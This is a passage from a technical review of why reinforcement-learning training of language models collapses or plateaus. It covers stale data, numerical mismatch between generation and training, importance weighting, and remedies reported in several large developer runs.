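where $N$ is the number of samples. If $p$ is 0.01, going from 16 samples to 512 makes this about 146 times smaller. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens, small samples sometimes made correct tokens less likely, but very large samples made all of them more likely.

BroRL provides some of the better evidence that limited exploration can cause a plateau. Its training plateaued even though the recipe already corrected for numerical mismatch with truncated importance sampling. The remedy was to sample 512 answers per prompt instead of 16, without changing the answers' age. But the larger sample also makes the gradient much less noisy, so the gain may not come from exploration alone.

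### Repeated passes over the same problems

Researchers often train on the same problems many times, and a model may improve on those problems while getting worse at others. In *RLoop*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO on 17,000 mathematics problems. The training reward rose for more than 700 steps, but accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at around step 300 and then declined. The gradient began to grow rapidly after about 600 steps, and training collapsed near step 750, after about 45 passes over the data.

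The model forgot how to solve some problems while it learned to solve others. Zeng and colleagues compared saved versions of the model and measured the share of test problems that an earlier version could solve but a later one could not. This share often exceeded 10 per cent and reached 35 per cent for versions far apart in training. Later in the run, the model forgot problems about as fast as it learned new ones, so its overall score stopped rising.

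Their remedy, RLoop, repeats a cycle of two stages:

1. Run reinforcement learning for 200 steps and save the rollouts.
2. Keep only correct answers to hard problems, those that the model solved less than 10 per cent of the time.
3. Return to the model from the start of the cycle and train it to imitate these answers.
4. Use the result as the starting point for the next cycle.

Microsoft AI restarted its runs in a similar way after a collapse, whereas RLoop restarts on a fixed schedule. The table shows average accuracy over 32 attempts and pass@32, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 32 attempts. Both are percentages averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

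| Model | Accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.8 | 47.6 |
| Plain DAPO, 600 steps | 31.5 | 48.3 |
| RLoop, three cycles of 200 steps | 34.4 | 55.7 |

Plain DAPO left pass@32 lower than before training on three of the four benchmarks, so the model had become more reliable on some problems but could no longer solve others. RLoop raised pass@32 on all four. Over 800 steps of reinforcement learning, RLoop's gradient norm, a measure of the gradient's size, stayed below 0.3, while plain DAPO's exceeded 50 before the collapse.

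Low entropy cannot explain this collapse, because entropy generally rose during the plain run. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the model was overfitting after so many passes. Their comparison doesn't test this, because it changes only the restarts. A run of the same length on many more problems would. The largest ScaleRL run made about 18 passes over its problems without collapsing, and more over the hard ones, because it dropped problems that became easy. Song and colleagues' Llama models could fail after little more than one pass. The number of passes alone is therefore a poor predictor of collapse.

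The restarts would also help if old data or numerical mismatch caused the instability, because each cycle returns to earlier weights after 200 steps, long before the plain run became unstable. RLoop's stability therefore shows that restarting works, but it doesn't identify the cause.

### Answers that reach the length limit

Answers often grow longer during training, so more of them reach the maximum length and get cut off. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with 768 rollouts per update usually became unstable when 10 to 15 per cent of answers were cut off. Performance then fell and did not recover without intervention.

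Their stable runs cut off far fewer answers. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the share cut off stayed below 5 per cent for more than 90 per cent of training, though it sometimes approached 7 per cent in the run with 2,048 rollouts per update, which remained stable. With the larger Scout model, it never exceeded 2 per cent. ScaleRL keeps answers short by interrupting long ones at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens with an instruction to stop thinking and give a final answer.

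Khatri and colleagues note that cut-off answers reduce the number of useful rollouts in a batch. This can't be the whole explanation, because losing 15 per cent of 768 rollouts leaves about 650, and ScaleRL also trained successfully with 512. The missing answers are the longest ones and often belong to the hardest problems, so they aren't a random sample. A rising share of cut-off answers may also be a symptom of a model that has begun to ramble, and it is a useful warning either way.

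*Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes a 7-billion-parameter model, trained with Clip-Cov, whose score on MATH500 fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000. Its answers had grown to the length limit, and the share that contained a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. Almost every answer then failed, so most groups of answers had identical rewards and gave no gradient. Clip-Cov also had no effect on most of these updates, and the model never recovered.

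Uniform groups explain why that run stayed broken, but not why the answers became so long. Old data remains a possible trigger in the ScaleRL experiments too, because the unstable runs allowed a lag of up to seven or eight updates. The full ScaleRL recipe allowed the same lag and stayed stable, so lag alone did not cause the failure.

### Tool calls that lose their structure

A model that uses tools must generate one special marker to open a tool call and another to end its turn, and the surrounding software can't run a call with misplaced markers. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how models stop following this format. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on 300 tasks that required several tool calls.

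At first, the Qwen2.5 model kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate, but then fragments of the tool-call format began to appear in ordinary replies. Eventually, most outputs consisted of the marker that opens a tool call followed immediately by the marker that ends the turn. The reward dropped suddenly to almost zero. Qwen3-1.7B was more stable, but gained little and sometimes got worse.

Hao and colleagues argue that the model could still use tools, because it still performed relatively well on tests with a different format. Training had made the special markers far too likely in the original format. The reward depends only on the outcome of a whole task, so it gives little guidance about where each marker belongs.

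Training Qwen2.5 to imitate correct tool calls before reinforcement learning prevented its collapse. Qwen3 still collapsed occasionally, but only after reaching a much higher score. Alternating between imitation and reinforcement learning also improved stability, though the resulting models did worse on unfamiliar formats and content. Mixing correct examples into the rollout batches was less reliable, partly because those examples differed too much from what the model would have generated.

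These experiments vary the kind of guidance but not the age of the data or the numerical precision, so numerical mismatch remains a serious rival explanation. Liu, Li and colleagues also saw tool-use runs collapse and traced the cause to this mismatch. According to Marek and Ryabinin, mismatch can make a token more likely even when it earns no extra reward, which could also produce a surplus of special markers. Better examples might keep the format intact regardless of what first disturbed it.

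### Self-training that rises and then collapses

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming problems. A program checked each answer and gave it a reward of 1 or 0. In one run of the larger model with plain REINFORCE, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 25 to 81 per cent in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Penalties for moving the weights too far did not prevent the fall.

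That was a single run, but Lin found the same pattern in repeated tests with ten successive stages of 20 steps each. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the score at the end of a stage was about 17 percentage points below that stage's peak, under both REINFORCE and GRPO. GRPO kept more of its progress from one stage to the next and finished at 20.7 per cent, while REINFORCE finished at 11.8 per cent.

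Stopping early helped REINFORCE. Lin started each stage from the best version of the previous one and ran it for only three steps more than the previous stage had taken to reach its peak. REINFORCE then finished at 22.2 per cent. Under the same rule, two of three GRPO runs improved and the third collapsed in the final stage.

Lin attributes the decline to over-optimization, in which the model narrows its answers to a few patterns that had earned rewards. The model trained on the same problems throughout, so a change of task cannot be the cause. But the experiments compare update rules, penalties and stopping points, and these comparisons do not distinguish over-optimization from other possible causes, such as old data or numerical mismatch.

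The reward is a more likely cause when it comes from the model itself. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that need no known solutions. Some reward the model for being confident, while others use majority voting, which rewards the most common answer among its rollouts. Majority voting makes the correct answer more likely if 60 per cent of the rollouts give it, but reinforces a mistake if 45 per cent agree on one wrong answer and only 40 per cent are correct. Once all the rollouts agree, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing more, even if the answer is wrong.

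He, Zuo and colleagues show that these methods all reinforce the answers the model already tends to give. In their experiments, every method improved performance at first and then damaged it. The choice of starting model affected the timing of the collapse more than the training settings did. Training on a small set of problems avoided the collapse.

Other early tests used rewards based on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. In these tests, performance kept improving without the same collapse. This suggests that the earlier runs failed because their reward depended on the model's own confidence.

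## Is old data harmless once the numbers match?

Most of the collapsed runs described in earlier sections combined old data with a numerical mismatch, so either could have been responsible. If the mismatch alone causes the collapses, developers can make the two programs' arithmetic identical and then allow a large lag. If old data is dangerous by itself, they must also limit the lag or take smaller steps. A few experiments change either the age of the data or the mismatch while holding the other fixed.

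### Two factors in one weight

Lu splits the importance weight into one factor for each cause. The numerical factor, $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$, is 1 when the two programs compute the same probabilities from the weights that generated the rollout. The staleness factor, $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, is 1 when those weights have not changed since.

*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, gives realistic values. The two programs' probabilities for a token typically differed by about 0.001. But for a few tokens, the generating program gave a probability above 0.4 and the training program gave one as low as 0.01. Suppose later updates raise the training program's probability for such a token from 0.01 to 0.012. The numerical factor is 0.01/0.4 = 0.025, the staleness factor is 0.012/0.01 = 1.2, and the full weight is their product, 0.03.

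An implementation of GRPO that uses only the staleness factor gives this token a weight of 1.2, which is 40 times too large, because the generating program picks the token 40 times as often as the trainer's probabilities imply and the update doesn't correct for that. For a more typical token, the probability might be 0.500 in the generating program, 0.501 in the trainer, and 0.550 after some updates. The factor for the difference between the two programs is then 1.002 and the staleness factor is 1.098, so staleness accounts for almost all of the weight's difference from 1.

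LongCat-Next reports that one badly mismatched token was often enough to ruin a whole answer. Some countermeasures only delayed the resulting entropy explosion by a few steps. Strict filtering kept the affected answers out of training.

### Why both factors must stay close to 1

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain when token-level weights are good enough. They work on Alibaba's Qwen models. The exact objective uses the whole-answer weight. If each token weight is $1+\delta_t$, then for small $\delta_t$

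$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t) \approx 1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t.$$

The sum on the right differs from the sum of the token weights only by a constant, so both have the same gradient. A trainer that uses token-level weights therefore approximately optimizes the exact objective. The approximation is called first-order because it keeps each $\delta_t$ but drops products such as $\delta_1\delta_2$.

Those products are negligible only when the policies are very close. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.01 per cent more likely, the exact weight is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. If each becomes 1 per cent more likely, the exact weight is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11. Even if the changes are independent and partly cancel, a typical token's probability must change by no more than 0.1 per cent for the weight of a 10,000-token answer to typically stay within about 10 per cent of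 1.

This argument applies whether $\delta_t$ comes from arithmetic or from updates. Identical arithmetic removes one source of error, but old data can still make the approximation fail if the policy has changed enough since the data was generated.

### Which combinations kept a 30B model stable

Zheng, Lin and colleagues tested this on a mixture-of-experts model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, in experiments that took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. They generated text in FP8 and trained in BF16 to make the mismatch large. The model trained on 4,096 math problems, and each update used 16 answers to each of 64 problems. Generation and training alternated, with one, two, four or eight updates from each generated batch.

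MiniRL, the paper's basic method, multiplies each token's contribution by the full weight $\pi/\mu$, capped at 5. It decides which tokens to clip from the staleness factor alone, so a numerical error cannot trigger clipping. It computes the advantage as the reward minus the group's average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

They also compared two forms of routing replay. R3 replays the generating program's expert choices and affects both factors. R2 replays the experts that the training program chose with the old weights, so it brings the staleness factor closer to 1 but does not change the numerical factor.

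| Updates per batch | Age of the oldest data | Best combination | Combinations that collapsed or became unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fresh | Importance weights alone | No importance weights, with or without R3 |
| 2 | 1 update | Weights, clipping and R2 | No clipping, or no replay |
| 4 | 3 updates | Weights, clipping and R3 | No clipping, no replay, or R2 instead of R3 |
| 8 | 7 updates | Weights, clipping and R3 | R2 instead of R3 |

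With fresh data, the importance weights correct only for the mismatch between the two programs. Removing them made training collapse quickly and entropy fall sharply. R3 made the programs agree more closely, but it neither prevented this collapse nor helped when the weights were kept. Ma and colleagues had found R3 helpful in on-policy training. Zheng, Lin and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Ma and colleagues used shorter runs, of at most 180 steps, and more precise generation, in BF16.

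Dividing each answer's contribution by its length, as GRPO does, left on-policy training stable but lowered accuracy. This supports the theory, since the division makes the token-level objective a worse approximation of the exact one.

With two updates per batch, the weights were no longer enough to keep training stable, even though half the updates still used fresh data and the rest used data only one update old. Combining clipping with R2 restored stability. Because R2 does not change the numerical factor, its success is good evidence that the staleness factor contributed to the collapse.

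But all of these runs had a large mismatch, so we cannot tell from them whether the same old data would be harmful with exact arithmetic. The result may also be specific to mixture-of-experts models, where a small update can send a token to a different expert and greatly change its probability. This cannot happen in a dense model. Identical kernels would not prevent it, because the update itself changes the router's scores.

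Old data did not lower the peak accuracy of stable runs. Once Zheng, Lin and colleagues had found a stable combination, on-policy and off-policy runs reached similar peak scores on 90 competition problems.

### Removing the mismatch and putting it back

The Qwen experiments corrected for the mismatch but left it in place. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a way to remove it. A team at ByteDance built VeXact, a generating program that uses the same model code and batch-invariant kernels as the training program, FSDP, so both programs give every token exactly the same probability. The team then trained the same models with rollouts from VeXact and with rollouts from vLLM, which reintroduce the mismatch.

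The first experiments used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so all the data was fresh. With vLLM, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its reward on AIME 2024 problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 reward of 0.534. A dense model, Qwen3-1.7B, was also much more stable with VeXact.

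This is the clearest evidence that a mismatch can cause collapse by itself, because neither run used old data and both used the same learning algorithm. Qwen's on-policy runs without importance weights also failed quickly.

The ByteDance team then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and four updates per batch, so the oldest data was three updates old. With vLLM, they tried two common ways of computing the importance weight. In *recomputation*, the trainer calculates $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and divides by it, which leaves only the staleness factor. In *bypass*, the trainer divides by the probability $\mu$ that vLLM recorded, which gives the full weight.

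| Rollouts from | Importance weight | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact | $\pi/\mu$, equal to $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ | Stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM, recomputation | $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM, bypass | $\pi/\mu$ | Fell to about 0.4 |

VeXact also stayed stable with two other random seeds, and it did better in further tests with a Llama 3.2 model and with a different set of problems. In this set-up, a lag of up to three updates was therefore harmless once the numbers matched, whereas training with the same lag and a mismatch failed.

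Recomputation fails because it leaves out the numerical factor. The resulting error systematically shifted the contributions of tokens from correct and wrong answers by different amounts, so it could bias one update after another. Although the reward was already falling, the distance between the current and old policies, as the trainer computed it, stayed close to its value in the VeXact run for the first 700 steps. A developer who monitors only the staleness factor can miss this kind of failure.

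Bypass includes the numerical factor but still failed. The ByteDance team's explanation is that the optimizer improves the policy as the training program computes it, but a separate program generates the answers, so some of the improvement may exist only in the training program's calculations.

In the first 10 steps of training on grade-school mathematics problems, updates moved the probabilities of 17.3 per cent of tokens in the opposite direction to their advantage with vLLM, and of none with VeXact. The zero is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, so an update that raises one token's probability can lower another's even when the arithmetic is exact.

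The ByteDance team also stabilized training without removing the mismatch, by capping each token's numerical factor at 2 and discarding whole answers in which the two programs disagreed too much. The results closely followed those of the VeXact run. Discarding answers based on the numerical factor worked better than using the full weight, which also changes as the model learns.

Such corrections may not be enough in other settings. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026), which presents another system with identical arithmetic, reports that training can still collapse when developers reduce the mismatch without eliminating it.

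### Much older data with exact arithmetic

Jian Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA Research and the company Inferact tested much larger lags with REINFORCE Zero. They aligned the two programs' kernels, which makes the numerical factor 1, and multiplied each token's contribution by its full importance weight. They did not clip the weights or reject samples.

Shen, Hu and colleagues ran the method at lags of 2 and 8 updates on mathematics problems and at a lag of 64 on tasks in which the model used tools. They report that training stayed stable for as many as 20,000 updates, almost three times the length of the largest ScaleRL run. The model also learned at a lag of 64, but this separate result does not imply that training stays stable for 20,000 updates at that lag.

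Shen, Hu and colleagues explain the results by saying that lag changes token probabilities smoothly, so importance weights can correct for it, while the mismatch fluctuates. Without aligned kernels, the mismatch persisted despite the weights. If this explanation is right, clipping and rejection mainly protect a run against numerical errors, and developers can drop them once those errors are gone.

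This contradicts a simple reading of the Qwen experiments, in which unclipped training collapsed at a lag of one update. The Qwen runs had a large mismatch and used a mixture-of-experts model whose routing could change with every update, so they do not refute the claim for exact arithmetic. But the first-order theory predicts success at a lag of 64 only if the updates were so small that token probabilities hardly changed.

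The importance weights may also explain much of the success. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training a model for long tool-use tasks, found that plain REINFORCE worked for single-turn reasoning but got worse in large asynchronous runs. The model's developers added truncated importance weights. Plain REINFORCE has no importance weights, so its decline is weak evidence of how well REINFORCE Zero would work without aligned kernels.

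Some methods tolerate old data with no claim that their arithmetic is exact. TOPR, by Le Roux and colleagues, can train on fully offline data, all of which comes from a policy that training never updates. Methods with ordinary clipping also tolerated old data in tests by Marek and Ryabinin, and in tests by Zheng, Zhao and Chen at a lag of 256.

### Why other runs collapse when the lag grows

Xu and colleagues, however, found that plain GRPO can collapse when only the lag changes. The table compares their Qwen3-1.7B runs with the runs that removed the mismatch.

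| Experiment | Objective | Lag in updates | Mismatch removed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Plain GRPO | 0 | No | Stable |
| Xu and colleagues | Plain GRPO | 8, 16 or 32 | No | Collapsed |
| VeXact experiments | GRPO | Up to 3 | No | Declined or collapsed |
| VeXact experiments | GRPO | Up to 3 | Yes | Stable |
| REINFORCE Zero | Unclipped importance weights | 64 | Yes | Learned |

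The runs of Xu and colleagues show that lag can determine whether a run collapses, but not that it would do so with exact arithmetic. Lag may make a collapse happen sooner when the mismatch would have caused one later anyway. Xu and colleagues' asynchronous runs collapsed after about 130 to 220 steps, whereas the GRPO run with vLLM and recomputation in the VeXact experiments took more than 1,600 steps to reach a reward near zero. Qi and colleagues observed that the mismatch grows before a collapse, which fits this idea if biased updates from old data also make the model more sensitive to rounding.

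FP16 provides another partial test. In the stress test by Huang and colleagues, where lag clearly played some part, using FP16 only delayed the collapse. The delay suggests that numerical error contributed too. If a small mismatch can grow as training proceeds, reducing it may only delay a collapse, and REINFORCE Zero may have succeeded because it removed the mismatch completely.

The objective is another important difference. An objective that doesn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does, such as MiniRL's, would avoid the feedback that Song and colleagues attribute to that division. Unclipped weights also keep tokens that GRPO would remove from the update. Old data could therefore be much more dangerous under plain GRPO than under REINFORCE Zero, even with the same arithmetic.

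Learning rates matter as much as lags in this comparison. If the boundary that Song and colleagues measured for Llama models depends on the average lag and applies to other methods, a constant lag of 64 would be safe only below a learning rate of about $2\times10^{-8}$, a fiftieth of the common value of $10^{-6}$. A stable run well above that rate would show that the boundary does not carry over to aligned training with unclipped weights, but not whether the kernels or the weights were responsible.

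The successful VeXact runs are consistent with both views. Their data lagged by at most three updates, less than in any run that Xu and colleagues saw collapse, so old data might still become dangerous at a lag of eight or sixteen updates.

### An experiment that would decide

The table doesn't include plain GRPO with a lag of at least eight updates and no mismatch. Xu and colleagues' set-up would suit a test of this combination, because their runs failed quickly and VeXact already works with Qwen3-1.7B. VeXact's own GRPO runs needed only one machine with eight GPUs.

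Researchers could train the model at lags of 0, 8, 16 and 32, with both vLLM and VeXact. They would keep the problems, batch size and learning rate the same, use several random seeds, and continue the VeXact runs for several times as long as the vLLM runs survived. If the VeXact runs collapsed at about the same steps as the vLLM runs, old data alone would be enough to end a run. If they stayed stable at every lag, old data would be dangerous only when combined with a mismatch. If they collapsed later, that would suggest that both contribute.

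Running the same grid with REINFORCE Zero's unclipped weights would separate the effect of the objective from that of the kernels. If, at a lag of 16, aligned training failed with GRPO but stayed stable with unclipped weights, identical arithmetic would not be enough without the right objective. If training with unclipped weights also stayed stable with vLLM, alignment would not have been necessary at that lag.

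Researchers should also repeat any collapsing VeXact run at half the learning rate. If Song and colleagues are right, the run should then last about twice as many updates or stop collapsing.

In all these runs, the generating program should use the same weights for the whole of each answer. If it changed weights mid-answer and kept the old KV cache, as PipelineRL does, even identical kernels could not make the numerical factor exactly 1, and the experiment would mix the two causes again.

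## Do the remedies hold in long, large training runs?

Researchers mostly test remedies on models with a few billion parameters, for a few hundred updates. Li, Ling and colleagues, for example, ran one experiment on six GPUs, four for generation and two for training. In a short test, a remedy that only delays collapse can look like one that prevents it. If plain GRPO collapses at update 150 and a remedy delays the collapse until update 450, an experiment that stops at update 400 would end too early to show it.

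Developers now train on a far larger scale. The startup Reflection AI used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks to train Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. That is about 7.1 million GPU-hours, 70 times as many as the largest ScaleRL run. According to Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, took about 5 per cent as many GPU-hours as pre-training, while Beam's took more than 1.7 times as many as its pre-training. Thinking Machines trained a newer model, Inkling 2 Small, by reinforcement learning on 2,048 GPUs for nine days.

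### How five developers handle old data

Five technical reports give enough detail to compare: *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), *GLM-5* (2026) from the Chinese company Zhipu, *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) on a coding model from the company Cursor, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Schedule | Limit on old data | Corrections and filters | Reported trouble |
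|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Large batches, several updates from each | Set by the number of updates per batch | Replay of experts and sampling; masking of some wrong answers | Instability in some settings without masking |
| GLM-5, tool-use stage | Asynchronous, new weights every $K$ updates | Discards a rollout if its oldest tokens are too old | Two-sided token masking; optimizer resets; removal of crashed tasks | Rapid decline in reinforcement learning with some kernels |
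| Composer 2 | Asynchronous, new weights mid-rollout | Scheduler balances speed against staleness | Replay of experts; matched 4-bit arithmetic | Divergence with two kinds of 4-bit arithmetic |
| Solar Open 2 | Asynchronous, new weights mid-rollout | Depends on the share of fresh tokens | Two-sided token masking; removal of crashed tasks | Risk of training mostly on short answers at the start |
| Beam | Asynchronous, new weights after every update | No strict cap; average lag of five updates | Replay of experts and sampling; 32-bit output layer; time limits | Memory failures, some caused by repetitive text |

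GLM-5's developers used fresh data for mathematics, science and programming problems, and switched to asynchronous training only for long tasks with tools. They record which versions of the model contributed to each rollout, and discard the rollout if the oldest version is too far behind. Suppose versions 10 to 13 each generated a quarter of a rollout and the trainer is at version 15. With a limit of four versions, they would discard the rollout, even though its last quarter is only two versions old. Solar Open 2's rule depends on the share of fresh tokens instead, so a long rollout can be kept even if a few tokens at the start are old.

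The lengths of these runs are hard to compare. DeepSeek describes the reinforcement learning for V3.2 as "thousands of steps". Zhipu's description of GLM-5's training doesn't include the number of updates. Reflection reports weeks, GPUs and rollouts, but measures progress as a percentage of the run instead of in updates. Its twelve production jobs generated more than 80 million rollouts, and the figure of 100 million also includes preparatory runs and a later stage that merged two models. Those 80 million rollouts would be enough for 39,000 updates with ScaleRL's larger batch of 2,048 rollouts, or about 6,700 with Microsoft AI's batch of up to 12,000.

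### What Beam's measurements show

The median rollout in Beam's training took about 12 minutes, but 2 per cent took more than an hour. About one update in five used at least one rollout that had taken more than six hours. As in PipelineRL, when the weights were updated, rollouts in progress continued with the new weights.

The largest source of lag was the difference in finishing time between rollouts in the same group. GRPO needs the rewards of the whole group to compute the advantages, so a rollout that finishes quickly has to wait for slower attempts at the same task. Shortening the queue of finished groups would not remove this wait.

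*Beam Model Technical Report* also gives a rare measurement of how much of the difference between the two policies comes from old data. Just after a restart, when all rollouts came from the current weights, the KL divergence between the generating and training programs was 0.000087. During normal asynchronous training, its median was 0.00022. If the two sources of error are independent, about 40 per cent of the normal value came from numerical mismatch and 60 per cent from old data. The numerical part was just over a ninth of the value Ma and colleagues measured with expert replay in a smaller model.

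A KL divergence of 0.00022 corresponds to a typical difference of about 2 per cent in a token's probability. Over a rollout of 10,000 tokens, independent differences of that size would typically multiply or divide the whole-answer weight by about 8. The first-order argument of Zheng, Lin and colleagues requires whole-answer weights close to 1, so it does not guarantee that Beam's training works. The run was stable anyway, so that condition is stricter than necessary.

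The size of the gradient stayed in a narrow range, with its 99th percentile less than twice its median, and showed no lasting upward trend. Entropy did not collapse either. The average negative log-likelihood of the generated tokens, which is high when the model is uncertain, rose from 0.37 to 0.50. Among reasoning tokens it rose only from 0.63 to 0.69, and among final-answer tokens it fell from 0.25 to 0.06. Most of the overall increase therefore probably came from reasoning tokens making up a larger share of the output.

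Reflection mentions no importance-weight correction for the remaining lag. It calls its method "GRPO-style", so the objective may still have included ordinary clipping. If Reflection used nothing stronger than clipping, carefully matching the two programs was enough at an average lag of five updates. The VeXact experiments gave a similar result for a much smaller model at lags of up to three updates.

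Beam's scores kept improving, and Reflection saw no sign of a plateau. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the model solved 35 per cent of the tasks after 79 per cent of the run and 41 per cent at the end. But the developers changed the mix of training tasks five times and introduced harder programming tasks 83 per cent of the way through. The improvement therefore does not show that the same recipe would have avoided a plateau on a fixed set of problems.

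### Remedies that several developers chose

Replaying the generating program's expert choices is the most common remedy in these reports. DeepSeek has done it since an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, and calls it crucial for stability. Cursor and Reflection do it too, and Reflection also froze the routers' weights. It kept the replay because the routers' inputs still change as the rest of the model learns.

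DeepSeek and Reflection also restrict the trainer to the tokens that the generating program was allowed to choose from. Both exclude the least likely tokens during generation, because one strange token can ruin a long answer. Reflection used *nucleus sampling*, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 99 per cent and rescales them to add up to 1. For example, tokens with probabilities of 0.900, 0.095 and 0.005 become two tokens with probabilities of about 0.905 and 0.095. If the trainer ignored the rescaling, every generated token would have an importance weight slightly below 1. These errors are all in the same direction, so they accumulate instead of cancelling. At 0.995 per token, the weight of a 1,000-token answer would be only 0.007.

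Masking is also common, though the rules differ. For tool-use tasks, GLM-5's rule removes a token from the update whenever its importance weight is above or below a fixed range. When a token in a wrong answer has become much more likely, GRPO's clipping would keep it, but GLM-5's rule removes it. Zhipu calculates the weight using the probability recorded during generation, because computing the old policy exactly would require storing many earlier versions of the model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* adopts the same rule.

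*Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, an online survey, finds that three more models (Ring-1T, INTELLECT-3 and Nemotron-3 Super) were trained with masking. It lists MiniMax M2.5 and Laguna-M.1 as trained with capped importance weights instead.

DeepSeek applies its mask to whole answers, and only to wrong ones. It removes an answer with a negative advantage if

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\mu_t}{\pi_t} > \delta,$$

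where $\mu_t$ and $\pi_t$ are the probabilities that the generating program and the current model give to token $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\delta$ is a threshold. The rule therefore removes wrong answers that have become much *less* likely. Huang and colleagues describe it as removing answers with large importance weights, which is the reverse. DeepSeek's version guards against the danger that Le Roux and colleagues identified, in which training keeps pushing down an answer that the model has almost stopped giving.

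Several developers also remove rollouts that failed for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a crash in its software environment. Otherwise, the model would learn to avoid correct actions. If more than half of a group's rollouts are valid, GLM-5's developers repeat valid ones to replace those removed. If not, they discard the group. In a group of 16 with ten valid rollouts, they would add six copies. This keeps the group at its full size, but the copied rollouts count more than once.

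Recomputing the KV cache after each change of weights seems less important than the other remedies. According to *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, the Magistral and Nemotron-3 Super teams both tried it and found no benefit. Beam's developers compromise by keeping the old cache until the model finishes its current turn, then recomputing the cache for the earlier text under the new weights before the next turn.

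### Failures that developers report

The clearest failures in these reports are numerical. GLM-5, like GLM-5.2, has a component that selects earlier tokens. Replaying its selections is impractical because it makes 2,048 of them at each position. With selection kernels that could give different results for the same input, performance dropped drastically after a few steps, and entropy fell sharply. Switching to a slightly slower kernel that always gives the same result fixed the problem. The developers also froze the component during reinforcement learning.

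Composer 2 does part of its calculations with 4-bit numbers, which can represent only a few values, so the software has to multiply them by scaling factors. The standard format includes one factor shared by many tokens, so the result for one token depended on the other texts in the batch, and later tokens could affect the calculation for earlier ones. *Composer 2 Technical Report* attributes training divergence to this format, and Cursor switched to a separate factor for each token.

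A second fault in Composer 2 took longer to appear. Training diverged after roughly a hundred steps when the 4-bit calculations used a fast, approximate form of division. Exact division prevented this. Cursor has used the same shortcut in its 8-bit calculations since its first Composer model without causing divergence, so a shortcut that is harmless in one number format can still end a run in another. A test of fewer than a hundred steps would not have revealed the problem.

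*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further, describing batch-invariant kernels meant to make pre-training, post-training and generation match bit for bit. This shows that identical arithmetic is practical for a large developer. DeepSeek presents the kernels as useful for debugging and for analysing stability, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of runs with and without them.

Some of Microsoft AI's runs collapsed even though the developers had tried to minimize the mismatch. This is the strongest reason not to treat a large run as proof that a remedy works.

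### What the reports leave out

Developers rarely show what would have happened without a remedy. DeepSeek states that masking helped in "certain training scenarios" but does not compare collapse times with and without it. Zhipu resets GLM-5's optimizer each time it sends new weights to the generating program. This could interrupt the steady drift that Song and colleagues describe, as ProRL's resets might, but Zhipu gives no results from a run without the resets. Zhipu also does not report GLM-5's limit on lag, and DeepSeek does not report its threshold $\delta$, so other researchers cannot reproduce either rule exactly.

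Restarts also make it harder to judge whether the remedies hold. Reflection recorded 99 hardware and software failures during Beam's main reinforcement-learning run, and 89 of them needed no manual repair. About 16 per cent were failures of the training program, or roughly one every two days. After each of these, the system restored a copy of the model and optimizer from at most two updates earlier, then generated new rollouts.

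Such a restart briefly removes the old data. Khatri and colleagues found that restarting could stabilize an 8-billion-parameter model, so the interruptions may have helped Beam. But they are unlikely to explain its stability on their own, because the optimizer kept its averages and the lag soon built up again.

In the company's public account, as reported by Deutscher (2026) in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, Reflection trained Beam with practically no cluster downtime. The technical report shows that 77 per cent of the pre-training period went into steps that the developers kept, but gives no equivalent figure for reinforcement learning. Deutscher also describes a system that restores a run to an earlier point when it detects certain data errors. If developers use such a system during reinforcement learning, they need to report how often it restores a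 run, because doing so can also undo the beginning of a collapse.

Many of the newer methods, including GAC, VCPO, VESPO, GMC-GRPO and the adaptive clipping of Yang and colleagues, have no known use in a large run. The online survey lists M2PO among its corrections but names no developer that uses it. Timing is part of the reason, since the reports on DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Composer 2 came out before Yang and colleagues published their method in July 2026. Score centering has spread faster, and Lambert lists StableReinforce, a method from the training service Tinker, and the model Ripple-65B among its adopters.

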